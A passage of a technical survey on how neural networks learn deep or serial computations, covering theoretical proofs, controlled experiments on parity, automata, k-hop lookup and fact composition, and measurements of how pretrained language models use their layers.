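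Ren, Wang and Lee define the general class by extending the older idea of a *staircase function*, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Each term multiplies the previous term by one new input, so a learner can learn the terms one at a time. In a *hierarchical staircase function*, each new term is a product of at most a fixed number D of the terms already available, starting from the single inputs. Multiplying two terms can double the number of inputs involved, so a function of d inputs may need only about log₂ d levels.

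Their network learns these functions one layer at a time. Each layer receives the original inputs and the products the previous layer kept. The layer forms every product of up to D of these values, fits a weight to each product in turn, and sets the small weights to zero, which drops those products. If the same product appears twice, the first copy accounts for all of its correlation with the target, leaving nothing for the second to fit. For the deep quadratic function with 64 inputs, the procedure considers at most 8,129 candidate products in each of seven layers.

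They also prove that networks with a fixed number of layers can't approximate the deep quadratic function once d is large. The result covers networks with polynomial width, smooth activation functions such as tanh, and limits on the size of the weights. Such a network behaves almost like a polynomial whose degree is far below √d, so it misses the products of √d or more inputs, which always make up at least a third of the function's squared norm. The network can capture some of the early terms, but its root-mean-square error stays above ¼ on a function whose root mean square is 1.

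### Partial credit from a random grammar

The *random hierarchy model*, which Francesco Cagnetta and co-workers introduced in 2024, is a simple artificial grammar, so it is closer to language than products of signs are. It starts from a single symbol, the label, and rewrites it as a string of s symbols, choosing at random among m rules. It then rewrites each of those symbols the same way. After L rounds the string has sᴸ symbols, and the task is to recover the label from this string alone.

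*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a convolutional network with L layers can learn the task from roughly mᴸ examples. Cagnetta and co-workers had conjectured that figure, along with a much larger one for shallow networks, m raised to the power sᴸ. With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 5, the strings have 32 symbols, and the two figures are 1,024 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, ignoring smaller factors. The figure for shallow networks is still unproven and rests on simulations and heuristic arguments.

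The method works because of synonyms, which are short strings that the same hidden symbol can produce. The grammar is unambiguous, so each short string comes from only one symbol, and synonyms carry the same information about the label. The bottom layer learns to predict the label from a single short string. It can't do this well, but its predictions are nearly the same for synonyms and different for other strings, so they can represent the hidden symbol. The next layer repeats the process on a string that is s times shorter.

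The signal is weakest at the bottom level, where, with random rules, the predictions for two strings that aren't synonyms differ by about m^(−L/2). Detecting a difference of size ε takes about 1/ε² examples, so detecting this one takes about mᴸ.

All this requires the rules to leave some correlation between short strings and the label. Suppose the only symbols are 0 and 1, where 0 becomes 00 or 11 and 1 becomes 01 or 10. After three rounds, the label is the parity of eight bits, and a pair of bits at the bottom gives no information about the label. The layer-by-layer method therefore fails at the first layer, although this grammar has the same tree structure as any other with s = 2 and L = 3. Ren, Dandi and colleagues prove that randomly drawn rules avoid this problem with high probability, at least when the numbers of symbols and rules grow slowly with the length of the input.

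They generalize from this case that training layer by layer is enough under three conditions. First, the label correlates with the lower-level parts of the structure. Second, the lower layers don't overfit to the higher-level parts, since later layers can't repair that. Third, the next layer can use the features that a layer learns by fitting the label. They don't claim that these conditions are necessary.

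### Intermediate answers in the training data

The deep quadratic function needs only about log₂ d levels. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) reaches far greater depths by giving each example many labels that supply the intermediate answers. The easiest labels are simple functions of the input, and the harder ones are simple functions of easier labels. A photograph might have labels for dark regions and curves, then for wheels and windows, and then for cars.

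Daniely proves that a residual network trained one layer at a time learns all the labels in polynomial time, for any distribution of inputs. The training doesn't use information about which labels build on which. Any computation of polynomial size can appear as one of the labels, including a serial one that needs polynomially many steps. For example, eight-bit parity becomes easy if each string also comes with the parity of its first two bits, its first three bits, and so on, because each parity needs only the previous one and a single new bit.

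The guarantee requires a very deep network. After a layer gets a label right, further layers have to push its output closer to +1 or −1 before the next level can use it. With a million training examples, this takes more than 500 layers for each level of the hierarchy by Daniely's formula. The proof needs that many, but real networks may well need fewer.

Daniely suggests that something similar could partly explain the success of large language models, because the internet contains an enormous number of labels, from very simple to very complex. This is plausible for text that includes worked solutions. But the theorem requires every example to come with all of its labels, and Daniely notes that real examples usually come with only one of the labels that apply. Nobody has shown that the labels in ordinary text are complete enough for a similar guarantee.

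### What the proofs leave open about ordinary training

The three positive results get their partial credit from different places, and each builds some knowledge of the task into the learner.

| Proof | Where partial credit comes from | Inputs | What the learner has built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren, Wang and Lee | The target contains the smaller products | Uniform random signs | Layers that multiply up to D values |
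| Ren, Dandi and colleagues | Short strings correlate with the label | Strings from the grammar | Windows that match the grammar's branches |
| Daniely | The data include labels for every level | Any distribution | Bounds on the number of levels and the difficulty of each |

All three train the layers one after another, while ordinary training changes them all at once. It is unclear whether training them together makes learning easier or harder. Untrained upper layers can obscure the signal that reaches the lower ones, so Ren, Dandi and colleagues leave them out while training a lower layer. But joint training also lets the upper layers help correct mistakes in the lower ones, and Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li give an example where layer-by-layer training fails without this correction. Ren, Wang and Lee list end-to-end training on more standard architectures as an open problem.

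*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to get closer to real networks. It studies a simplified limit in which training starts from very small weights and the layers learn in turn. Training pushes each layer toward a feature φ, a combination of the previous layer's outputs, whose square correlates strongly with the label y. The network can learn the feature once the true correlation, the average of y × φ², clearly exceeds the noise from having only n examples. That noise shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so features with weaker correlations need more data.

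On this account, depth helps when every intermediate step of the target shows up as a simple correlation in the representation built so far. Dandi and colleagues call this *low-degree compositionality*. They tested the criterion on the task of telling animals from vehicles in a standard set of small photographs, and the network learned features at close to the predicted numbers of examples.

In their worked example, one quadratic step turns d random inputs into √d hidden features, and a second turns those features into a single number. Methods with fixed features need about d⁴ examples to learn a function of this type, but learning the hidden features first should take only about d^2.5. For d = 100, that is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million. Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) study the same kind of target in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*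 and are more cautious. Their own derivation of the saving depends on an unproved conjecture about recovering the first layer's features, although the error in their simulations falls near the predicted point.

Better proofs of this kind still wouldn't show whether training prefers deep solutions, because none of these theorems gives it a choice between a deep solution and a shallow one that works equally well. With a fixed number of layers, Ren, Wang and Lee's learner can't approximate the deep quadratic function when d is large, because each layer multiplies at most D values. Its success with more layers therefore shows that training can find a deep solution when the learner's design rules out a shallow one. The negative results don't show a preference either, because gradient descent fails on the stripes for lack of signal in almost any direction and doesn't find a shallow solution instead.

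The theory therefore supports the view that gradient descent can learn depth under a certain condition, rather than that it generally prefers to avoid depth. In the settings with positive proofs, training can build a long chain if each stage lowers the loss, or matches its own label, once the earlier stages are in place. This agrees with the informal greedy argument, in which a chain that earned partial credit at every step was the easiest solution to find. How often real tasks offer such partial credit is an empirical question.

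## Controlled experiments on tasks with a serial and a parallel solution

Researchers study what networks learn when a task has both a serial and a parallel solution by building small tasks for which they already know both. They train a network on synthetic data and look inside it for signs of either method. Then they test it on inputs unlike the training data, because the two methods tend to fail on different ones.

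### Three ways to find the parity of eight bits

The string 10110110 contains five ones, an odd number, so its parity is 1. At least three methods find this.

A *serial update* reads from left to right and tracks the parity of the bits so far, flipping it at each 1. On this string the running parity goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last value is the answer. A *tree* splits the string into the pairs 10, 11, 01 and 10, whose parities are 1, 0, 1 and 1. It combines those into 1 and 0, and then into 1. *Counting* adds up the 1s to get 5 and takes the remainder after division by 2. A transformer can do the addition with one attention head that gives every position the same weight, and an MLP can then turn the total into a parity.

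| Method | Rounds for n bits | Intermediate variable | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial update | n | Parity of the bits so far | 0 or 1 |
| Tree | log₂ n | Parity of a block of bits | 0 or 1 |
| Counting | 2 | Number of ones | 0 to n |

All three methods give the correct answer for every string, but they differ in what a network has to learn. The serial update and the tree both use a single rule for combining two bits, which has only four cases. An ordinary MLP has no built-in way to tell odd from even, so to use the counting method it has to learn the parity of each total separately. Training doesn't teach it the parity of totals that never occur in the training data.

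### How a shallow network can imitate a long process

Parity is a simple job for a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. If q is the state, σ the input and δ the rule, then

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

The position of a walker moving left or right along a corridor follows a rule of this form, and so does the arrangement of a Rubik's Cube. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked how many layers a transformer needs to carry out T such updates. They call a solution a *shortcut* if its depth grows more slowly than T. They focus on shortcuts whose width grows only polynomially, since an exponentially wide network could memorize every answer.

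Every automaton provably has a shortcut whose depth grows as log T, where T is the number of inputs. The shortcut is a tree in which each node holds a function describing what its block of inputs would do to every possible starting state. A node can't hold just a state, because the state in the middle of a string depends on everything before it. For parity, the only two functions are "keep" and "flip". For a cube, the function is the combined effect of several turns. A network can compute the functions for all the blocks at once and then combine neighbouring blocks in pairs, so 100 inputs take seven rounds.

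Many automata have even shallower shortcuts, whose depth doesn't depend on T. The proof of this builds on a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which breaks an automaton into simple components that feed into one another, somewhat as a whole number breaks into primes. *Solvable* automata need only counters that wrap around and memory cells that an input can overwrite. One transformer layer can run either kind of component, and the number of components in a row depends only on the number of states. For the walker in a corridor, Liu and colleagues found a shortcut whose depth is two for a corridor of any length. It finds the last time the walker touched a wall and counts moves from there.

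Tracking shuffles of five objects is the standard example of a task that isn't solvable in this sense. It has a constant-depth shortcut only if two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal. TC⁰, which limits what a fixed-depth transformer can do in one pass, contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can solve when each gate can read any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are on. In NC¹, each gate reads only two inputs, but the circuit's depth can grow as the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and most complexity theorists think the reverse is false. If they are right, no transformer with constant depth, polynomial width and limited numerical precision can track five objects through arbitrarily many shuffles, because the depth has to grow with log T.

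### Gradient descent finds shortcuts, and they break on unfamiliar counts

These theorems are about what transformers can represent. To find out what they learn, Liu and colleagues trained small ones, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 automata. The inputs were random strings of 100 symbols, and the model had to give the automaton's state after every symbol. For each automaton, at least one model got more than 99% of the states right on new strings, including for shuffles of five objects. Memorization can't explain this, because the models were trained on at most a million of the at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings. More complicated automata needed more layers, as the theory predicts.

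The 99% figure is for the best of 20 runs. Training was unstable, and in some runs accuracy rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues managed to interpret only a few simple models and don't claim that the networks use the exact constructions from the proofs. In a model trained on the corridor task, they did find attention heads that picked out the nearest wall.

The experiment shows that gradient descent can find parallel shortcuts, but not that it is biased toward them. A serial solution needs one layer per update, so a 16-layer model that solved the task with 100 updates had to use a shallower solution. The training data also included the correct state after every symbol, which gave the model feedback on intermediate steps. When Liu and colleagues hid more and more of these states, transformers sometimes failed to learn the five-object task. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol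 at a time and carries a state forward, still learned it.

They then tested the parity models on strings with a different proportion of ones. In training, each bit was equally likely to be zero or one, and accuracy dropped as the proportion of ones moved away from half. Accuracy also depended on the number of ones in the string, as expected if the models count them. A random string of 100 bits has between 40 and 60 ones about 96% of the time, and 80 or more only about once in 1.8 billion strings. A million training strings would almost certainly include none with that many ones, so the MLP never had to learn the parity of such high totals.

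Accuracy also fell sharply on strings longer than those in training, partly because the later positions had never appeared in training. Randomly shifting the positions during training reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. LSTMs made no mistakes in either test.

Liu and colleagues repaired the transformers by training them to write down the state after each symbol and to attend mainly to recent symbols. The next state then depends only on the last written state and one new bit, and training covers all four combinations of the two many times. The repaired models kept perfect accuracy on unfamiliar proportions and lengths. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that gradient descent can find solutions that write down the state for some state-tracking tasks, even in a one-layer transformer.

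Later work suggests that transformers struggle with this task because they lack a serial path, and not just because its format is artificial. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues rewrote shuffle tracking as a programming session in which print statements reveal some of the variables. Suitable recurrent networks learned this version, but transformers still failed. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), two-layer transformers that could pass an internal result from one position to the next learned to track five objects in sequences of every length in their training data, up to 16 shuffles.

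### Two ways of tracking a shuffle

Accuracy alone can't show which algorithm a model uses. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the internals of models trained to track three or five objects through 100 shuffles. They mostly fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model.

They considered four algorithms:

- a *sequential* algorithm that applies one shuffle per layer
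- a *parallel* algorithm that finishes in a constant number of layers, which is known to exist for three objects
- an *associative* algorithm, which is the tree of combined shuffles described above
- a *parity-associative* algorithm that works out early whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, and uses a tree for the rest.

The two algorithms move information through the layers at different rates. In the associative algorithm, the vector at each position holds the combined effect of the last 2 shuffles after one layer, and this number doubles with each further layer. After five layers, the associative algorithm has finished the first 32 positions, while the sequential algorithm has finished only about 5.

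Li and colleagues tested for this in two ways. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the current order of the objects from each layer. They also used activation patching, in which they changed the first shuffle in a list and then restored the original internal states for the first few positions at one layer. In the trained models, the number of positions they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially from layer to layer.

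All the models Li and colleagues describe fell into two groups, associative and parity-associative. They found no sign of the sequential algorithm, which a network with a dozen or so layers couldn't have used for 100 shuffles anyway. More surprisingly, they also found no sign of the constant-depth algorithm for three objects, although it would have fit easily. So training didn't produce the shallowest solution available. They point out that their signatures are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model uses it, and the real mechanisms are probably messier.

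The parity-associative models are a good example of greedy learning. With three objects there are six possible orders, so a uniform guess has a loss of ln 6 ≈ 1.79. Knowing the parity rules out half of these orders, which lowers the loss by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The parity-associative models first learned the parity over the whole length of the training lists, using heads that attend to the shuffles with an odd number of swaps, and only then learned the exact order. The associative models learned both together. They tended to converge faster, reach a lower loss and do better on longer lists, so the easy partial solution seems to have made the full solution worse.

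The algorithm a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, and hardly at all on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they started from pretrained weights and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Sometimes changing only the order of the training examples changed which algorithm a model learned.

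Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a model learned by training it on another objective first, so the result on this task depends heavily on the starting weights. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even if they started from pretrained Pythia weights. Models that first learned to predict the next symbol in documents with recurring topics always went on to learn the associative algorithm. Training first to predict random symbols had no effect.

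### Each extra layer doubles the length of the chain

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied the *k-hop* task, which looks even more serial. It repeats the induction circuit's lookup k times, each time starting from the token just found. In the string "bcabebdea", the last token is a. The previous a is followed by b, and the b before that one is followed by c, so the two-hop answer is c.

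A transformer can do this in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. The first two layers give every position a pointer to the position one hop away. In the third layer, each position copies the pointer stored at the position it points to, so its own pointer now reaches two hops. Each further layer doubles the reach again. All positions do this in parallel, including those that don't affect the final answer.

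Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on a mixture of tasks that required following k hops, with k from 0 to 16. Models with four layers did well up to k = 4, those with five up to k = 8, and those with six up to k = 16. Each added layer roughly doubled the longest chain they could learn, which matches the formula's growth of one layer for every doubling of k. A six-layer model that followed one hop per layer would have stopped at about five hops. The attention patterns also matched the pointers in the theoretical construction.

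As in the automaton experiments, the longer chains ruled out a serial solution. The mixture of tasks also helped, because the answers for small k are the intermediate results for large k, much like the extra labels in Daniely's theorem. The experiment therefore shows that training can find a deep parallel algorithm when each stage helps answer some of the training questions, but not what would happen if the data contained only 16-hop questions.

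### Chaining facts from memory

In the k-hop task, the input contains everything the model needs. A different problem arises when a model has to combine facts stored in its weights. A model that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". This takes two steps in sequence, because the model has to identify Michelle before it can look up her birth year. Michelle is the *bridge entity* that connects the two steps.

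Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on an artificial world of this type. It had 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 random facts about each entity, or 40,000 facts in all. They set aside 5% of the facts, which the models learned individually but never saw in a two-step question. The training data contained all 40,000 individual facts, plus 273,600 two-step questions, with their answers, built from the other 95%.

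Wang and colleagues trained a model that fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions about familiar facts. They continued training, and after roughly 50 times as many steps, the model answered nearly all of these questions correctly. This is *grokking*, generalization that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. But on questions that combined two unfamiliar facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

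Early in training, the model used a *memorizing circuit* that connected each combination of an entity and two relations directly to an answer. Later, a *generalizing circuit* took over. Its lower layers looked up the first fact and produced the bridge entity by layer 5, and its upper layers combined that entity with the second relation to look up the second fact. The bridge entity was already present in layer 5 when grokking began, but it had little influence on the answer. That influence grew strongly during grokking.

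Wang and colleagues explain the switch by how much each circuit has to store. The memorizing circuit has to store all 313,600 items in the training data, while the generalizing circuit stores at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers. Weight decay eventually makes the model use the circuit that stores less, and stronger weight decay sped up grokking. A higher ratio of two-step questions to facts, which gives the memorizing circuit more to store, also sped it up. At a ratio of 18 instead of 7.2, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data.

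Of the experiments so far, this one has the clearest choice between a shallow and a deep solution. A single-step lookup table and a two-step chain both fit the data, and the model had enough capacity for either. It learned the table first, as the greedy argument predicts, and later switched to the chain, as a simplicity prior would suggest. Which solution a researcher finds depends on when they stop training and how hard the data are to memorize.

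### Why comparison worked where composition failed

Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare facts, for example to decide which of two people is younger. They used 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and each attribute had one of 20 ordered values. Ten percent of the facts were unfamiliar, appearing in training only as single facts. The models grokked again, and this time they also learned to compare entities using unfamiliar facts.

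The circuit for comparison is parallel. The lower layers look up both values at the same time, and the upper layers compare them. The model therefore stores each fact only once, in the lower layers, whether or not the fact is familiar. Composition requires the second fact to be stored in the upper layers. Training didn't push the model to store unfamiliar facts there, because no training question used one as its second step.

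With automata, the parallel solutions broke on unfamiliar inputs and the step-by-step ones held up, while with facts the opposite happened. Both results make sense because a later part of the network can be relied on only for the intermediate values it received from earlier parts during training.

| Task and method | What the later part receives | What training covered | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
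| Parity by counting | The number of ones | Mostly totals that are common in random strings | Fails |
| Parity with written steps | The last parity and one new bit | All four combinations | Works |
| Composing two facts | A bridge entity and a relation | Only pairs used as a second step | Fails |
| Comparing two facts | Two values | Nearly every pair of values | Works |

In the comparison task, the 20 possible values form 400 ordered pairs. Training included 7.2 comparisons for each familiar fact, or 129,600 in total, which is about 324 for each pair. An unfamiliar fact about someone's age still produces one of the same 20 ages, and the upper layers have compared that age with every other one many times. In the composition task, each familiar fact served as the second step about seven times on average, but none of the 2,000 unfamiliar facts ever did.

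On this account, parallel methods aren't inherently brittle. In *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025), a model with a built-in parallel scan (a tree of this type) was trained on lists of 4 to 18 shuffles of five objects. Its error stayed very low in tests of up to 180 shuffles, and it did better than an ordinary transformer. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, however long the list is, so a combining step that has learned to handle them all can also work on longer lists. The associative models of Li and colleagues, by contrast, failed on lists not much longer than those they were trained on. One likely reason is that an ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer, so a longer list needs an extra level of the tree that no layer has learned to carry out.

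An earlier study supports the same conclusion. In *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023) trained graph neural networks to search, sort and analyse graphs by showing them the intermediate steps of an algorithm. The networks were trained on inputs with at most 16 items and tested on inputs with 64. Those that learned parallel algorithms trained much faster than those that learned sequential ones, and their predictions were often much better. The parallel algorithms need fewer rounds, so errors have fewer chances to build up, and fewer parts of the network have to preserve their information while idle.

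### Testing the explanation by changing what the upper layers see

If the upper layers fail only on facts they have never had to look up, models should still handle an unfamiliar fact in the first step of a question. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the composition experiment with separate tests for each step. The models eventually learned to answer questions in which only the first fact was unfamiliar, but they failed whenever the second fact was unfamiliar.

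Zhang and colleagues also found that, for a single fact, the model has already looked up the answer by layer 5. The remaining layers only translate it into an output, which a simple linear map can imitate almost perfectly. Training on single facts therefore doesn't train these layers to look up facts. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the unfamiliar facts, giving them internal vectors for the entity and relation instead of tokens, performance on the failed questions improved substantially, even though this extra training included no two-step questions.

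He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, changed the training data instead, using transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. They added questions that paired each unfamiliar fact with familiar ones, so that every fact appeared as both a first step and a second step. The models then learned to combine two unfamiliar facts within about 300,000 training steps, compared with about a million without the extra questions, and the logit lens showed the same path through the bridge entity. The researchers conclude that grokking adds facts to a path the model has already formed for familiar ones, rather than suddenly discovering a new way to reason.

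Adding only the questions with an unfamiliar second fact still produced an accuracy curve that looked like grokking, but the bridge entity no longer appeared in the middle layers. These models later failed to combine new facts with old ones. Late generalization alone therefore does not show that a network has learned a serial algorithm.

Another way to cover the missing cases is to have the model write out the bridge entity. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used the same artificial world but trained the model to produce the bridge entity before the answer. The model then combined unfamiliar facts almost perfectly. Once the bridge is a token in the input, the second lookup resembles recalling the single fact that the model learned.

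### Sharing layers, and the two-hop curse

Wang and colleagues had suggested sharing weights between the lower and upper layers, so that a fact stored once is available for both steps. Researchers call this recurrent depth, and they call models that use it *looped* transformers.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested it with a block of four layers on the same kind of data. A model that ran the block twice learned to combine unfamiliar facts, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does the same amount of computation, stayed at zero accuracy. The looped models first memorized the training data, then generalized to new questions about familiar facts, and much later to questions about unfamiliar ones. Running the block four times instead of twice cut the training needed from about 7,000 passes through the data to 2,000.

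Kohli and colleagues also trained looped models on longer chains in a smaller world, adding one fact to the chain whenever a model mastered the current length. One model took over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four facts. It then reached 19 with very little extra training, which suggests that the hard part was finding the rule to repeat. With more loops at test time than in training, models could answer questions with longer chains than those they were trained on. A model that had learned chains of 16 facts reached 24. But too many loops made the answers worse.

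The 16-step model ran its four layers eight times, so it used about two layers per fact. This is serial growth, unlike the doubling that Sanford and colleagues found. The difference probably comes from where the links are. In the k-hop task, every position in the input can hold its own pointer, and the model can combine all the pointers at once. A model that combined two stored relations before it knew the entity would have to represent the result for all 200 entities in this world, which is much more work than looking up one fact after another.

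Sharing layers doesn't fully remove the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' looped model, accuracy was 97% when only the second fact was unfamiliar and 84% when both were. On natural-language facts, the same type of model scored 79% and 66%. *DiscoLoop* (2026) also found that looping made two-step answers possible but left accuracy far from perfect, especially on unfamiliar facts. Its explanation is that looping solves the problem of where a fact is stored but not how the model represents it. The bridge entity arrives at the second lookup as an internal vector, but the model learned the fact starting from the entity's own token. If the network represents the two differently, the lookup can fail even though the fact is stored. He and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they taught new facts to their finished models. The models could use a new fact as a first step almost immediately, but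 not as a second step.

The same failure in larger models is known as the *two-hop curse*. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports on four pretrained language models, including GPT-4o, that learned artificial facts through further training. The models recalled each fact perfectly and could combine the facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. This result does not establish how well language models combine facts they learned in pretraining.

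*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the curse to how training stores the facts. Ordinary training stores a fact as an answer to produce, but the second step of a chain has to start from an internal representation of an entity. When the new facts were stored in the form the second step uses, the models combined them more often than they combined facts they already knew. Better training can therefore remove much of the curse, so it isn't a fixed limit on what a model can do in one pass.

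## How pretrained language models use their layers

The transformers in those experiments were small, and most of them learned a single task that rewarded chains of steps. A pretrained language model learns from all kinds of text, and it may have far more layers than it needs to predict most next words. Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has 80 layers. A model's *effective depth* is the number of layers it uses to build on earlier results.

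The idea that deep networks may behave like shallow ones is older than today's language models. In 2016, Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie described residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum, as ensembles of relatively shallow networks. An ensemble combines the answers of several models, so it can lose one without failing. The description fits the algebra of the sum because a signal can go through each layer or around it. Three layers therefore contain eight paths: one goes around all the layers, three go through one, three go through two, and one goes through all three. Researchers have to measure how much the long paths matter in a trained model.

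### Late layers that hardly depend on one another

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much later layers depend on earlier ones in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. They ran a model on grade-school math problems and recorded what each layer added to the residual stream, then ran it again with one layer skipped and compared what every later layer added. If a later layer uses the skipped layer's result, what it adds should change. They kept the largest relative change over all tokens and prompts, so that a dependence that matters only occasionally would still show up.

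In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what later layers added. Skipping a layer in the second half changed their additions much less, but affected the prediction of the current token about as strongly. The late layers therefore contribute to the prediction without relying much on each other's output, as one would expect of parallel circuits.

To test whether the model reuses a layer's results, they also skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on these later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

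Several other measurements change at about the same depth. Each layer's output is a fairly constant fraction of the residual stream through the first half, but this fraction drops sharply near the middle. Layers just before the middle tend to erase part of what the stream contains, while later layers tend to strengthen what is there. The provisional predictions read with the logit lens also start to approach the final ones at this point. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token.

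The model still contains some chains. In tests that removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, most pairs of layers showed little dependence across tokens, but a few showed a lot, as an induction circuit would. Qwen 3 32B was also an exception to the general pattern. Its early layers seem to gather information without using one another's results from earlier tokens, and a single later layer seems to combine most of it. Most of the main results come from ten math problems, so small differences between models may not mean much.

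### Harder problems and the depth score

If a model solves a problem in steps, a problem with more steps should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a *depth score*, which is the average layer number weighted by how much each layer matters for later tokens:

d = Σ l × eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. If all four layers had the same effect, it would be 2.5.

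The score stayed flat as math problems got harder and as trivia questions required chaining more facts. A separate arithmetic test blanked one token of the problem at a time, at different layers. Every token mattered until about the middle of the model, where they all stopped mattering together, although a step-by-step calculation would need the later numbers for more layers.

This is good evidence against a method that uses a fixed number of layers for each step, but weaker evidence against the tree-like shortcuts that small transformers learn. Doubling the number of steps adds only one round to a tree, which would be hard to detect in an average over 80 layers and 20 problems per difficulty level.

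*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) applied the same methods to Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers and reduced each measurement to a single number, the effective depth. On the first measure, this is the point where layers switch from erasing to strengthening. On the second, it is the layer where the difference between the logit lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum. On the third, it is the first layer whose five most likely tokens overlap with the final five by more than 30%. The table gives the results on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, with the share of all layers in brackets.

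| Model | Layers | Switch to strengthening | Prediction gap halved | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 28 | 16 (61%) | 20 (75%) | 23 (86%) |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 28 | 16 (61%) | 23 (86%) | 24 (89%) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 27 (58%) | 40 (85%) | 45 (96%) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 43 (69%) | 60 (95%) | 61 (97%) |

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models use more layers but roughly the same share of them. That share depends heavily on the measure. By the first measure, the 32B model has finished its main computation at layer 43, while by the last, its leading candidates are only just in place at layer 61. The measures can also fail outright. For one small model on one set of math problems, the halved-gap measure gave an effective depth of 1, while the overlap measure gave 23. Because of this instability, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge, the numbers are better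 for comparing models than for estimating how many layers a model could do without.

They also compared the base models with versions that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of thought. This training didn't increase effective depth. On grade-school math, the switch came at layer 42 in the 32B reasoning model and at layer 46 in its base model. The reasoning models' better results therefore seem to come from writing more steps rather than doing more in each forward pass.

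Difficulty had little effect either. In the base 32B model, the switch came at layer 43 on HellaSwag and at layer 46 on both grade school math problems and problems from a demanding high school contest.

### The same work spread over more layers

If a deeper model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, a shallower model's internal states shouldn't be enough to predict the deeper model's states. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller one's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. This suggests that the larger model spreads the same kinds of computation over more layers.

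The study had the resources to test only one pair of models, both from the same family. A linear map also captures only what two models have in common. The larger model is wider as well as deeper and can do things the smaller one can't, so some of what makes it better must lie in the part the maps did not predict.

### Three ways to use many layers

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, asked what this kind of depth use implies for a model's loss. They distinguish three possibilities:

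- In *compositional assembly*, each layer builds new features out of those computed before it.
- In *procedural assembly*, the layers move the residual stream along a smooth path in small steps, and more layers allow smaller steps.
- In *ensemble averaging*, many similar layers each estimate the same thing, and their errors partly cancel.

Under compositional assembly, a simple token should need only a few layers, so its vector should stop changing early. The early layers of a deep model should also resemble those of a shallow one, because they compute the same basic features. Under the other two accounts, nearly every layer should change the vector a little, with smaller changes in deeper models.

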